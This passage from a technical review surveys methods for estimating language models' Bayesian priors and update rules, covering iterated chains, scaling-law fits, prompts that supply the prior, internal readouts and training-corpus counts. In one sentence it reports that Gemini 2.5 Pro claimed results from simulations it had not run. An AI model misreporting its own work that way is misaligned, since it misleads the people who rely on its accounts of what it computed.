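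Varying the chain's starting point doesn't reveal every failure. If a Bayesian with a uniform prior reports its posterior mean, $(h+1)/12$, instead of a random draw from the posterior, the chain's final distribution doesn't depend on the starting point but is too narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.22 compared with 0.29 for the prior. The two Claude models' bell-shaped results, centred on 0.5, could therefore come from priors broader than the results themselves.

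The model's likelihood must also match the one used to simulate new data. This is a reasonable assumption for ten coin flips. Zhu and Griffiths also asked GPT-4 when superhuman AI would arrive, given a year for human-level AI that they drew uniformly between 2024 and the previous answer. The median final answer was 2042, but it reflects GPT-4's prior only if GPT-4 treated the given year as drawn this way.

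Unlike Gupta and colleagues, they used an elicited prior to predict new answers. They gave GPT-4 the number of DNA fragments in which a gene was switched on, with and without a protein, and asked it to estimate how strongly the protein and the background causes affected the gene. The chains always used 16 fragments in each group, and the new questions used 8, 16 or 32.

| Typical error in predicting GPT-4's new answers | Uniform prior | Elicited prior |
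|---|---|---|
| Protein switches the gene on | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Protein switches the gene off | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The elicited prior correlated better with the answers in both cases (0.86 against 0.85, and 0.79 against 0.72). This is a real test on new questions, but the gain is small, and every model compared used Bayes' rule, so a non-Bayesian rule might have predicted the answers just as well. The paper has no such test for coins, because the prior only weakly affects the estimates.

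### Fitting a prior to a learning curve

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, inferred priors from how quickly a model improves as the prompt gets longer. Their formula treats the model as a Bayesian choosing between the right task, with prior weight $\rho$, and the alternatives. If the right task gives the correct answer probability $P^+$ and the alternatives give it $P^-$, then after $n$ examples the correct answer has probability

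$$P^-+\frac{P^+-P^-}{1+\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\left(\frac{P^-}{P^+}\right)^{Kn}}.$$

The number $K$, called efficiency, sets how much each example counts as evidence. Each of $M$ tasks needs its own $\rho$, $P^+$ and $P^-$, but all the tasks share $K$, so the formula has $3M+1$ parameters. A power law has $3M$, and the other two curves tested each have $4M$.

They first trained small transformers on the synthetic data of Xie and colleagues, using five equally common tasks. The Bayesian formula therefore had 16 parameters and the power law 15. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly uniform, as they should have been.

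| Relative error on synthetic data | Fitted to the whole curve | Predicted from the first 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian formula | 0.0279 | 0.0493 |
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 |
| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.1138 |
| Logistic curve in $\log n$ | 0.0268 | 0.0814 |

The Bayesian formula was slightly worse at describing complete curves but the best at extending them, which is harder. On seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, its average error was 0.163. The other formulas' errors ranged from 0.160 for the logistic curve to 0.168 for the power law, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that the results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it, because non-Bayesian curves fit equally well.

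The formula is a logistic curve in $n$. Its Bayesian content is mostly in its steepness, which should be $\log(P^+/P^-)$ if each example counts once. The free parameter $K$ lets the steepness differ from this value. If a model counts every example at half weight, halving $K$ makes the formula fit perfectly, so a faulty update rule looks like low efficiency. Examples contain different amounts of text and information, so there is no obvious correct value of $K$ for a real language model. The formula could still fail if different tasks required different values of $K$.

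### Giving the model its prior

Researchers can test the update rule alone by stating the prior and likelihood in the prompt. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) did this with invented protein classes, so the models could not rely on background knowledge. Each model received the prior over eight classes, the probability rules for each class and the results of up to six experiments, then gave a probability for each class.

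Five models released between 2024 and 2026, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, gave probabilities far from the exact posterior when they answered without reasoning first. On average, the probability they gave the true class ended more than 30 percentage points below that of an exact Bayesian who chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the newer models computed the posterior almost exactly. When the posterior had no simple formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported simulations it had not run, but it came close to the right answer once it could execute code.

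The prompt supplied a prior, so an unusual prior can't explain why models failed without reasoning, unless they ignored the one they were given. The reasoning models succeeded by writing out the likelihoods and applying Bayes' rule explicitly. Their success supports a different claim from the one about in-context learning, and it doesn't show what prior they would use if the prompt didn't supply one.

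Filbry and colleagues also found that a model's probabilities depend on the conversation. They asked for probabilities of related events and checked whether the answers followed the basic rules of probability. In almost every comparison, more than half the sets of answers broke a rule when each question was asked in a separate chat. When the questions were asked in a single chat, 10% of the sets from Gemini 2.5 Pro and one in 30 from Gemma 4 broke a rule. A prior elicited in one conversation may therefore not apply in the next.

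Evidence from inside a model can help separate its prior from its update rule. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of Gemma-2 9B trained to imitate a Bayesian assistant that recommends flights. Linear readouts of the model's middle layers partly recovered the beliefs that the assistant would hold before and after the latest evidence. Inserting a different prior into those layers also partly changed the model's recommendations. This supports the view that the model uses something like a prior, but the readouts' accuracy did not predict how closely the model's choices matched the assistant's. The result may not apply to ordinary language models, since this one was trained on a Bayesian's answers.

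### Counting in the training text

Some models have public training data, so researchers can estimate a prior without looking at the models' behaviour. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) defines such a prior from word counts. It multiplies the frequency of a key, such as an entity, by the frequency of a task among the passages that contain that key. This prior can favour a common pair of key and task even when the prompt supports a rarer one.

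Other work uses corpus counts without constructing a full prior. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) counts sequences of up to five words in the models' own training data, including The Pile, the public corpus used to train the Pythia models, and correlates their frequencies with the models' predictions. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) takes entity counts from Dolma, the public corpus for the OLMo models. It also applies them to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, but nobody outside the developers knows how much those models' training data overlaps with Dolma. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) also uses Dolma as a substitute for unpublished data.

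Frequency effects alone don't establish Bayesian inference. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found that GPT-4 counted the items in a list more accurately when the right answer was a common number, such as 100, than a rarer one, such as 83. The prior wouldn't affect an exact Bayesian's count, because the list determines the answer. If GPT-4's estimate of the length were noisy, Bayes' rule would pull its answers towards common numbers. The corpus would then determine the prior, but the amount of noise would have to be fitted. One could test this explanation by fitting the noise on some list lengths and predicting the errors on others.

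For coins, the prior can be tested directly because Gupta and colleagues included the Pythia models, which were trained on The Pile. One could count how often "heads" and "tails" follow the study's phrases in that corpus and compare the result with Pythia's forecasts before any flips. Passages that report two flips of the same coin would also reveal the strength of the prior. If the biases in the corpus were uniform, a head would follow a head two thirds of the time. A model that counted flips at half weight would forecast 0.60, and comparison with the corpus would show that the error lay in the update rule, not the prior.

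Such passages may be too rare for a reliable count, and the flips people invent for stories or exercises may not be independent. The comparison would also work only for models without instruction tuning, since that later training can change a model's forecasts in ways the corpus doesn't reflect.
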